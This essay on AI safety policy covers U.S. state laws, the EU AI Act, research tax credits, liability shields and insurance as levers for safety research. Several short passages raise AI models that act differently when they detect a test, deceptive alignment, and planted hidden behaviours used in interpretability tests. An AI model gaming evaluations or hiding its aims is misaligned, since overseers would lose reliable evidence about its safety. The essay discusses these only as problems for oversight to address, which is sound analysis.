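SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the law needs better rules on sharing information. Researchers can learn as much from a harmless failure as from a fatal one, and harmless failures will be much more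 common, so a reporting rule meant to help research should have a much lower threshold. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, which it once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to implement, publish and follow safety frameworks, according to Davis Polk. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have required developers to record their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul objected that the bill was too broad and not specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE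 Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

The act does give New York's financial regulator broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator might use that power to restore some of the detail about tests, which would let other researchers check the tests and build on them. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

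California may soon go further. In September it created a system for certifying independent organisations to review AI models, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In November Governor Newsom's administration recommended independent testing throughout training, development and use (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)).

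AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December, would put independent evaluators inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly supports it and describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. Such an evaluator could notice an experiment that staff abandoned when the results looked bad, which no published summary would show. But staff might write fewer notes if they know an outsider may read them, as happened with cybersecurity reports once lawyers expected courts to see them.

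### Europe's duty to keep up with research

The EU's AI Act is more demanding. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including tests in which experts try to make the model misbehave. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which "goes beyond best practice". Under the code, companies are expected to run both set tests and open-ended ones aimed at "identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Open-ended testing is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring research, because testers do not know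 in advance what to look for. Companies should generally also use independent outside evaluators.

Following the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the legal duties either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

A duty to follow the state of the art has the same drawback as negligence law, because a company that publishes a better test raises the standard it must meet. If every company waits for the others, they can all comply using old methods. A regulator can refuse to accept those methods even if the whole industry uses them. Kierans and colleagues cite an American case from 1932 in which a court found a tugboat's owner negligent because the boat had no working radio, although tugs commonly went without one. The comparison is weaker if no one has developed a better test yet, because radios were already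 available.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could fine companies only from August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, so it has much more reason to take open-ended testing seriously than it does a Californian safety plan. Developers send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where this helps to manage the risk, so other researchers may learn little from them.

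### Proof before sale

Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show that a drug is safe and that it works before selling it. Earlier law dealt only with safety, and a company could start selling a drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not object in time. Congress changed the law after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Companies then had to wait for approval and pay for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to show that their drugs worked.

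The FDA then re-examined the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (31%) ineffective. Companies had sold these drugs for years without discovering this because nobody had required them to check.

Peltzman, the economist who questioned car safety standards, found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half since the law changed in 1962. The number had started to fall before then, and it fell in other countries too, so the law was probably not the only cause.

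*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors, argued that AI developers should likewise have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable. It is hard to say what would prove this. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not, but a trial cannot measure the rate of catastrophes that have never happened.

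A model can pass thousands of tests and still fail dangerously often once it is widely used. If it has a probability p of failing dangerously on any one task, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a dangerous failure, a regulator can be 95% confident only that the model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. If it performs a million tasks a day, it could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure, and even those would prove little if the model behaved differently when it detected a test.

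A strict burden of proof could therefore create strong demand for interpretability, because evidence about how a model works might support claims that testing alone cannot. Until such evidence exists, the regulator would have to either ban the models or accept weak proof. If it accepted weak proof, companies would get good at preparing applications.

Drug law also rewards companies for specific studies. Companies seldom tested adult medicines on children, so in 1997 Congress offered six more months of protection from competition to any company that did the paediatric studies the FDA had requested in writing. The company received the extra months even if the drug did not work in children, which removed one reason to avoid a bad result.

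Li and colleagues calculated the return on nine of these drugs in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (2007). The studies for a typical drug cost $12.3 million. Companies' net returns ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. The return depended mainly on how well the drug sold to adults rather than on how much children needed the information.

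Benjamin and colleagues (2006) found that only 113 of the 253 paediatric studies produced under the scheme (45%) had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. An AI regulator could copy the written request, which specifies what the company should study. The regulator should also require publication and base the reward on the study's cost.

### A target that no one can meet

Technology-forcing rules set a target that existing technology cannot meet. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. No company knew how to do this in a mass-produced car. The penalty was up to $10,000 for each car that failed, more than most cars cost.

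The carmakers asked for more time, and in 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency gave them an extra year with a weaker interim limit. Hydrocarbon emissions had to fall by 63%, from 4.1 grams a mile to 1.5, instead of to 0.41. Even this led companies to fit catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones, to most cars of the 1975 model year. After further delays, the full carbon monoxide limit took effect in 1981, six years late, and Congress loosened the limit for nitrogen oxides.

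Gerard and Lave (2005) argue in *Implementing Technology-Forcing Policies* that car companies invested in research because they took the threat of enforcement seriously. Competition made it harder for them to claim that the emissions limits were impossible to meet. By early 1973, Honda had shown that a new engine could meet the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter.

Engineers had been working on the catalytic converter since the 1950s, before the targets were set, but lead in petrol ruined the catalyst. Carmakers could not solve this alone, so the government made large filling stations sell unleaded petrol from 1974. AI developers might also need public help to meet a target, such as computing power for the researchers who check the results.

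Anyone with the right equipment could also measure emissions in grams a mile. Most AI risks can't be measured so easily, but interpretability may allow a similar test. A public laboratory could take 200 copies of a model and train a hidden harmful behaviour into half of them. To pass, a developer would have to identify at least 90 of the 100 altered copies and wrongly flag no more than five of the others. If today's best methods found only 40, no company could pass without new research, and the regulator could measure progress each year.

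Companies might learn to find planted faults without getting better at finding natural ones, so the laboratory would have to keep changing the faults and hide how it plants them. A company may even cheat deliberately, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official test and cleaned the exhaust only while the test lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators exposed the fraud in 2015.

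### A fixed share for safety

Bengio, Hinton and co-authors also called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A legislature could make this compulsory.

If safety must be a share s of the total, a company that spends C on other AI research has to spend at least

S = C × s / (1 − s)

on safety. With a share of one third, this is half of C. Each extra dollar spent on making models more capable would oblige the company to spend 50 cents on safety, so the rule would also slow a race somewhat.

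A company with a $5 billion budget that now spends 5% of it on safety would have to raise its safety spending from $250 million to $1.67 billion. But if it persuaded its auditor that $1 billion of existing work on making models follow instructions, filtering spam and protecting its computers was safety research, it would need only about $417 million of new spending. More than two thirds of the apparent increase would be relabelling. Finding staff would also be hard. If each researcher cost $1 million a year including computing power, the full increase of $1.42 billion would pay for about 1,400 people, more than twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025.

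Computing power looks easier to audit than money. California's SB 27, also introduced on 7 December 2026, would make the largest developers report every month how they divide computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could set a minimum amount of computing power for safety. The bill would also limit the share that goes to frontier research and development.

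Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* but think companies could manipulate the figures. Each developer would choose how to count its calculations. Independent verification of the reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the limit on research and development takes effect. With a safety minimum, a company could also use up the required computing power by running an old test millions of times.

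A minimum share is most useful as a backstop, with outside experts grading a sample of the projects. It might stop a company from closing its safety team under pressure from investors, but it cannot make the team's work original.

### Regulating companies instead of models

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both use how much computing power went into a model to decide which developers owe the strictest duties. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan, who disagree with each other about liability, propose looking at the company instead, for example at whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball has since joined OpenAI.

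They argue that a threshold based on the size of a training run is a poor guide to risk, because developers keep finding ways to improve models without larger runs. Such a threshold can also catch a small company with one large model while missing dangerous activity at a big company. More important for safety research, much of what a regulator would want to know concerns the company as a whole rather than any single model. A company may use an unreleased system to automate its own research, drop a promising line of safety work or move computing power away from its safety team. A duty that begins when a model is released comes too late to cover these decisions.

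SB 27 partly follows this idea. It applies to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development, but it counts only work on models above 10^25 calculations. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies could avoid the limits by doing their research with smaller models, which are improving quickly. They recommend removing or changing the exemption for smaller models.

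Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes regulating frontier developers through compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one. SB 27 includes a similar delay but does not yet specify its length. A delay gives researchers time to study a model before its successor depends on it, though a company could use that time to run only the usual tests.

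David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. The criticism has some merit when a duty costs every company the same amount. A $20 million testing programme is 0.4% of a $5 billion research budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Thresholds that exempt smaller companies remove most of this burden. Mowshowitz defends the two California bills this way, as their main restrictions would apply to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

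Anthropic already does much of what Amodei proposes, so the plan might produce little additional research there and a good deal at less careful rivals. That would be a benefit, even if it also helped Anthropic commercially. The more worrying form of capture would affect the content of the research. If officials wrote Anthropic's current methods into law, researchers with a different approach would find it harder to interest companies. Specifying what a company must be able to show, but leaving the method open, would reduce this risk.

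### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes that early AI rules should aim to produce evidence. Governments often say that they need more evidence before they regulate, but the paper argues that companies hold most of it and decide what to study, so waiting for proof of harm rewards companies that produce none. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. The paper lists 15 goals for early rules, including registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

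The drug review supports this argument, because a requirement to check the products led to the finding that 1,051 of them did not work. SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in bad policies and acting late may expose people to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather facts for later rules.

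An early test of that aim will be the yearly summary of reviewed incidents that the Office of Emergency Services must publish from January 2027. If the threshold doesn't change, the first summary could omit the most instructive failures of 2026.

The main objection to testing rules is that they can narrow research to whatever is easy to measure. Once a law names a test, companies hire people to pass it, and researchers with other ideas lose funding. Some tests do not measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general ability, so a company could improve its scores simply by building a more capable model.

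This objection applies much more strongly to stated tests than to duties to disclose. Companies that must publish failed tests, or enough detail for others to repeat a successful one, can still choose their own methods. A regulator that requires tests could keep a few constant to track the trend, replace the rest each year without notice, and reserve part of every evaluation for open-ended work like that in the EU's code. Companies would complain that they could not predict their results, which would be a fair point if a single surprising result could block a release. The new tests could therefore start as a duty to investigate and publish, with no pass mark until researchers understand what the scores mean.

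## Rewarding safety research with tax credits, legal protection and insurance terms

Requiring companies to test and publish is effective only if officials know what to ask for and can make companies comply. Governments can also reward companies for safety research. A tax credit refunds part of the cost, and legal protection spares companies that do specified safety work from certain lawsuits. Insurance works less directly, because an insurer that pays for accidents at several companies may finance research that none of them would do alone.

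*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that rewards suit American politics better than mandates because they impose no costs on companies racing China. Illinois passed a law on frontier AI three months later, so mandates had more support in the states than in Washington. Arbel also expects rewards to help future regulators. If subsidised research produces a good precaution, courts can later treat it as part of reasonable care.

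### Tax credits for safety research

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2026) starts from the premise that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. The article proposes a tax credit for safety research and tax breaks for buyers of secure AI products. It also proposes taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety work.

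The research credit is modeled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded research on rare diseases. Arbel points out that drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He thinks AI companies need the same incentive. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time to its team working on controlling future superhuman systems, but according to Arbel the team got only 1% to 2%.

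Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases won approval in the decades after the act. The tax credit can't explain all of this, because the same law gave companies seven years of exclusive sales. Drug research also has a clear measure of success, which is regulatory approval. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft of the article, notes that AI safety has no such measure. The draft proposed starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refining them later. One of those categories was staff training, which is usually care rather than research.

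*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a more specific plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% credit that would expire after ten years. To claim it, a company would have to spend more on qualifying research than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public safety plan. The Treasury and the tax authority would run the scheme and could consult technical agencies on definitions. Axios reported in March 2025 that the group was asking Republicans to put the credit into that year's budget package, but the law Congress passed in July did not include it.

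### All the spending or only the increase?

The published formula is unclear about whether the 25% applies to all qualifying research or only to the increase over the previous year. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, which explains the group's plan, gives the example of an invented company whose $40 million of "qualifying investments" earns a 25% credit of $10 million, but includes no figure for the previous year. Read literally, the formula requires a company to exceed its previous spending and then gives it the credit on all its qualifying research. But Haykel also says that requiring an increase stops the credit from subsidising existing work, which would be true only if the credit covered the increase alone.

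Suppose a company raises its safety research from $100 million to $140 million.

| What the credit covers | Calculation | Credit | Public cost per dollar of increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All qualifying research | 25% × $140 million | $35 million | 88 cents |
| Only the increase | 25% × $40 million | $10 million | 25 cents |

Even the cheaper version may pay for research the company would have done anyway. If the company would have spent $130 million without the credit, only $10 million of its research is additional. Each dollar of additional research then costs the public $3.50 under the first version and $1 under the second.

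The example is also ambiguous because Haykel describes the $10 million as income on which the company would pay no tax. A $10 million credit cuts the tax bill by $10 million, but exempting $10 million of income at the 21% federal corporate rate saves only $2.1 million. Legislators would have to say which they meant and decide what to do for developers that make a loss and so owe no tax. Haykel suggests paying them the credit in cash or letting them sell it.

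Paying only for the increase gives companies almost no reason to do more research if the base is always the previous year's spending. An extra dollar of research earns a 25-cent credit this year, but it also raises next year's base by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. At a discount rate of 10%, that later loss is worth 22.7 cents today, so the company gains about 2 cents for each extra dollar.

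The company could collect more by bunching its spending. Steady spending of $100 million a year would earn nothing, but alternating between $60 million and $140 million would earn $20 million every second year at the same average. Safety teams can't work well with such uneven budgets, because they need permanent staff and projects that last for years.

A credit on all research spending, paid only when spending exceeds the previous year's, creates a different problem. A company that spent $100 million last year can spend $101 million this year and collect $25.25 million for $1 million of extra research. If it also adds a one-off $40 million project that year, its credit rises by $10 million. But the following year its normal budget of $102 million falls below the new base of $141 million, and it loses a credit of $25.5 million. After discounting, the project costs the company a net $13 million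 or so in credits. Companies therefore have a reason to raise their budgets slightly every year and avoid large one-off projects.

The simplified version of the existing federal research credit handles this better. It pays 14% of spending above half of the company's average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of spending earns the company 14 cents now but reduces its credit by about 2.3 cents in each of the next three years, for a net gain of about 8 cents. If the base were fixed before the law was public, the company would keep the full 25 cents. Officials could raise that base each year in line with the company's other research spending, to avoid paying for ordinary growth.

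A 25% tax credit would be enough to make some projects worthwhile if the company also faced strict liability. In the invented example of five similar companies, a project costing $12 million was worth $4 million to a company with no liability to outsiders and $10 million to one under strict liability. The credit would cut the project's cost to $9 million, so only the company under strict liability would go ahead.

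The tax credit would encourage much less research where companies fear their own findings. In the example of research becoming evidence, a $5 million study left the developer $15 million worse off. The credit would return $1.25 million of that, and the duty to publish would make it even easier for victims to use the findings as evidence.

Which costs qualify for a credit also matters, because experiments on large models need a lot of computing power. Under Treasury rules, the existing credit covers payments for the use of computers in research only if someone else owns and operates them away from the company's premises. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* argues that the rules may wrongly exclude computing capacity that a company reserves in another firm's data centre. A safety credit with the same gap could cover researchers' salaries without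 covering the computing power they need for experiments.

### Relabelling and how to catch it

A tax credit would give companies a strong reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight qualifying areas, and a company could find existing work to fit each one.

| Qualifying area | Existing work a company might claim |
|---|---|
| Security | Protecting its own computers from intruders |
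| Alignment | Making a chatbot follow instructions better |
| Transparency | Writing product documentation |
| Governance | Paying compliance staff |
| Data privacy | Obeying privacy law |
| Safety, meaning robustness and fail-safes | Fixing errors that annoy customers |
| Bias and fairness | Making a product work in more languages |
| Human-AI collaboration | Redesigning an app |

Arbel takes the problem seriously but doubts that companies would abuse the credit much. He argues that they already have enough incentive to work on capabilities, so devising elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational, especially if discovery would damage their reputation. This is a good reply to the fear that companies would secretly spend the money on more powerful models, but relabelling existing work as safety research requires neither diversion nor an elaborate scheme. After the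 credit, a dollar of new safety research still costs the company 75 cents, whereas relabelling a dollar of existing work earns it 25 cents and takes only some paperwork.

An auditor should first check the company's spending in the base year. A company could define safety research narrowly when it calculates its old spending and broadly when it calculates the new, so the law should require the same definition for both. The auditor can then check how staff and computers were reassigned. If 40 engineers moved from "product quality" to "robustness research" in the month the credit began, but kept the same manager, code and deadlines, the company has probably just relabelled their work. If safety spending rises by $40 million while spending on similar product work falls by $40 million, the auditor should ask what the researchers are now doing differently.

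Tax auditors already question companies about expensive staff. Bloomberg Government's *Can Soaring Tech Salaries Still Qualify for R&D Tax Credits?* warns that if a company claims a multi-million-dollar wage, auditors may ask what the researcher did every day and how the company divided that person's pay, including shares, between projects. The answers can show that a researcher worked on a project, but not that the project produced new knowledge about safety.

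To check a claim, the tax authority would need outside experts to grade an anonymised random sample of the projects. If they rejected 15 out of 50, the authority could cut the claim by 30%, although with a sample this small the true share of projects that should be rejected could be anywhere from under 20% to over 40%. The experts should be especially suspicious of work whose only result is a higher score on a safety benchmark, since many of those scores rise whenever a model becomes more capable.

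The publication condition helps because a company that relabels an app redesign as safety research will struggle to write a paper about it. The proposal allows redactions for security, which some research on weapons or hacking would need. The experts should see the unredacted version, because otherwise redaction would become the easiest way to hide a project that contains no real research.

Penalties also have to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a company gains $10 million by relabelling and the authority audits one claim in ten, having to repay the credit costs it $1 million on average. To make cheating unprofitable, the company would have to owe more than ten times the credit if caught. But there are only a few frontier developers, so the authority could audit every large claim every year and use much smaller penalties.

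### Buyers, patents and medals

Most of the other rewards in Arbel's plan aim to make safer AI sell better. Businesses and individuals that bought certified AI services would get a tax credit of, say, 10%. He compares this with American tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products, and hopes that foreign AI developers would respond the same way.

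This would be an expensive way to buy research. If customers already spend $10 billion a year on models that qualify, the credit would cost $1 billion even if no developer changed anything. At $1 million per researcher, including computing power, the same money would employ 1,000 people. Certification could require new research if the certifier kept raising the standard, and Arbel wants updates once or twice a year. His suggested criteria include resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims. Certifiers would first need a test that a deceptive model could not pass.

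Arbel would also reward developers that lead on safety with priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Developers that wanted the contracts would have a reason to stay ahead of their rivals on safety, but officials would need to compare the companies' research, not just their promises.

Patents could reward a company for a discovery that its rivals copy. Arbel suggests requiring the inventor of a safety technique to license it to everyone on fair terms for a modest fee. In the example of the five companies, the project cost $12 million but, under strict liability, was worth only $10 million to the company that did it. A fee of $1 million from each of the four rivals would raise that value to $14 million and make the project worthwhile. Such patents would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't easily see which techniques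 a company used to train a model.

Finally, he proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. His precedent is the Baldrige award for quality in American business. A study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs that award, estimated its benefits at about 820 times its costs. He also cites a workplace safety scheme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. That figure is weak evidence, because the scheme admits only workplaces that are already safe. A medal costs so little that it may still be worth trying.

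The earlier draft of the tax article also included penalties. According to Narotzki, companies would pay tax surcharges for preventable risks and could lose past tax benefits after a serious safety failure. The proceeds would fund independent research and benchmarks. A company that had claimed $100 million in credits would have $100 million more to lose from an accident. It would also have a reason to hide failures, so the government should take back less from a company that reports a failure promptly and publishes what it learned.

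### Protection from lawsuits

Legal protection costs the government nothing, but it may deprive victims of their claims. It encourages research only if a company has to do new work to earn it. Four American proposals differ greatly in what companies would have to do to qualify.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Who judges the work | What victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's plan (2016) | Show a public agency that the system is safe | The agency's experts | Strict liability; they would have to prove negligence |
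| California's SB 813 (2025) | Obtain certification | A private body approved by the state | Some or all of their chance of winning a claim for injury or property damage |
| Federal RISE Act (2025) | Publish technical documents and known failures | Nobody in advance; a court if someone sues | Most claims against the developer over mistakes by professionals using AI |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Publish a safety plan and a report, and follow the plan until release | Nobody in advance; a court if someone sues | Claims over the largest disasters, unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally |

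*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by the lawyer Matthew Scherer, proposes that developers of AI systems certified by an agency be liable only for negligence, while developers of uncertified systems be strictly liable. This would give a company a strong reason to do whatever research the agency found convincing. Once its system was certified, though, the company would get little reward for finding a better precaution, because it would be liable only for negligence. Certificates that expired after a year or two would give it a reason to continue the research, provided the agency expected better evidence each time.

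SB 813 would have left the judgement to private organisations. An early version gave the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Trout and colleagues describe similar plans in which the government could revoke a certifier's licence. They warn that a law built around a poor standard may lead to superficial compliance, or lock in a test that has little to do with risk. Certifiers that compete for customers also have a reason to make their tests easy, since developers can choose among them. A regulator could check for this by secretly submitting a model with a known fault to every certifier.

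The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models at work. An injured patient could still sue the doctor. To qualify for the protection, a developer would have to publish how it designed and tested the model and warn professionals about known failures. This information could be useful to outside researchers, but a developer that searched less for failures would have fewer to disclose.

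SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, gives developers the most protection and requires the least work in return. The protection covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage, either through weapons such as biological ones or through criminal behaviour by a model acting on its own. The developer's published plan needs only a "high-level summary" of tests, danger thresholds and safeguards. It must say "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, so the developer can choose not to use any. The developer may redact trade secrets, and it keeps its protection even if it stops following the plan after release.

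In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe buys the basic safety regime for $10 million under strict liability. If a $1 million set of documents removed its liability, the regime would no longer save it money. A developer that cared only about money would drop the regime, and the total cost to society would rise from about $2 billion to $4 billion. Concern for its reputation, or fear that a court would call this decision reckless, might stop it, but the bill would have weakened its reason to be careful.

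The bill would also protect a developer that already has a similar safety plan if it agreed to follow the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice or let a US federal agency study its models. The EU requirements include open-ended testing, which is much closer to research. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already signed the code, so Illinois would be giving them immunity for work they had already promised to do. Federal access could lead to additional research if the agency had the staff to use it.

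OpenAI supported SB 3444, while critics called it unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill made little progress, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted a law similar to California's and New York's. From January 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the law's requirement for annual outside audits as the first of its kind. The enacted law therefore imposes more scrutiny than SB 3444 would have, without giving developers immunity in exchange.

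A legislature could protect developers from punitive damages only. In the example of the $5 million study, punitive damages equal to the compensation raised the developer's total cost from $35 million to $65 million. A developer that published the study and acted on it could be spared the extra $30 million, while victims would still receive full compensation. Skipping the study would still cost the developer less, at $20 million, so the law would also have to impose a duty to investigate.

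### Why an insurer might pay for research

An insurer gains from research that makes all its customers safer. Suppose one insurer covers the five companies in the earlier example and pays for all the harm they cause. The $12 million project prevents $50 million of harm, and the insurer saves the whole amount. If two insurers share the market equally, each saves $25 million and would still fund the project alone. With five insurers, each saves only $10 million, which is less than the project costs, so none would fund it alone, just as none of the companies would.

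Competition also makes it hard for an insurer to keep the savings from making its customers safer. Trout notes that a rival can then offer those customers cheaper policies. Customers may also decide that they no longer need insurance, unless the law requires it. Studies of other kinds of insurance have found that monopolies invest more in preventing losses, which fits this theory.

American car insurers solved the problem by founding a joint institute. Property insurers had done something similar in 1894, when they set up Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. Trout and colleagues describe the laboratory's later work on a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparks. The laboratory investigated the device and published a standard for it in 1996, and the device entered the national electrical code in 1999. Home fires involving electrical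 failures fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though the device can't explain the whole fall because much else changed in those years. Insurers no longer fund the laboratory, which shows that their early investment can create an institution that outlasts their support.

The same report proposes a joint AI research body to study failures that hit many insured businesses at once. Such failures are a serious danger when three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. Suggested projects include firewalls that stop malicious instructions from spreading between companies, circuit breakers that slow down groups of AI agents when they behave strangely, and ways to verify an agent's identity. A single business would gain little from inventing these, because they protect the network more than any one user.

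### What insurers covered in 2026

For now, few insurers have much to gain from safety research. Many policies do not mention AI, so insurers may be covering it without charging for it. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that the market was split, with no clear standard.

Other insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. In 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced an optional exclusion to general business liability policies for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). The insurer Berkley had already written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk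 Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) suggests that how widely insurers use these exclusions will depend partly on what customers negotiate when they renew. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new wording covers.

Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures such as invented facts and leaked data. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits at $50 million, a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest users will need. Developers face a much larger gap. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in October that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

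In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) worries mainly about businesses that want to use AI. Insurers' retreat from AI also matters for research, because an insurer that excludes a loss saves nothing by preventing it. Even Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, since one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers. Insurers that follow this advice will have reason to study how businesses use models, but not what happens inside the models.

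### Trout's plan for compulsory insurance

Trout wants the law to create the missing market. His employer insures AI risks, so it would probably benefit from greater demand for cover, but his plan would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each policy would cover at least about $2 billion and could not exclude dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure.

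Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate that makes thousands of businesses buy perhaps $100 million of cover each. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest technology companies would use captives, insurers that they own and that cover only them. A captive has no reason to question its parent's plans or fund research for rivals, so Trout would not let developers use one to meet the requirement.

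No ordinary insurer is likely to offer $2 billion of cover. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. At 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout therefore wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. It would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers to study the risks. If the developers refused, the government would make the insurance industry form a pool to cover them at a higher price.

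In Ramakrishnan's example, a discovery that made the best safety regime affordable was worth $15 million to the developer, too little to justify a $25 million project. Suppose a mutual insurer covers five such developers for $2 billion each, on top of their own assets. The discovery cuts each developer's risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, so the mutual's expected claims fall from $100 million to $10 million. It would fund the $25 million project and still save $65 million. Those savings would leave out most of the benefit to society, because $2 billion is only 1% of the damage a catastrophe would do in this example.

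Trout expects a mutual insurer to support research on dangerous abilities, on controlling AI agents that nobody fully trusts, and possibly on interpretability. He does not expect it to finance an entirely new way of building safe AI, because that would do nothing for the models its members already sell. Public grants would still have to pay for such work.

The nuclear industry is his main precedent. American nuclear operators have a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only members of the industry's own safety institute. The institute inspects plants, does research and grades operators, and its inspections affect their premiums. The industry founded both bodies only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Another insurer was already covering and monitoring the plants before the accident and did not prevent it. The institute also relies on the federal regulator,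 which can revoke a plant's licence if pressure from other operators fails.

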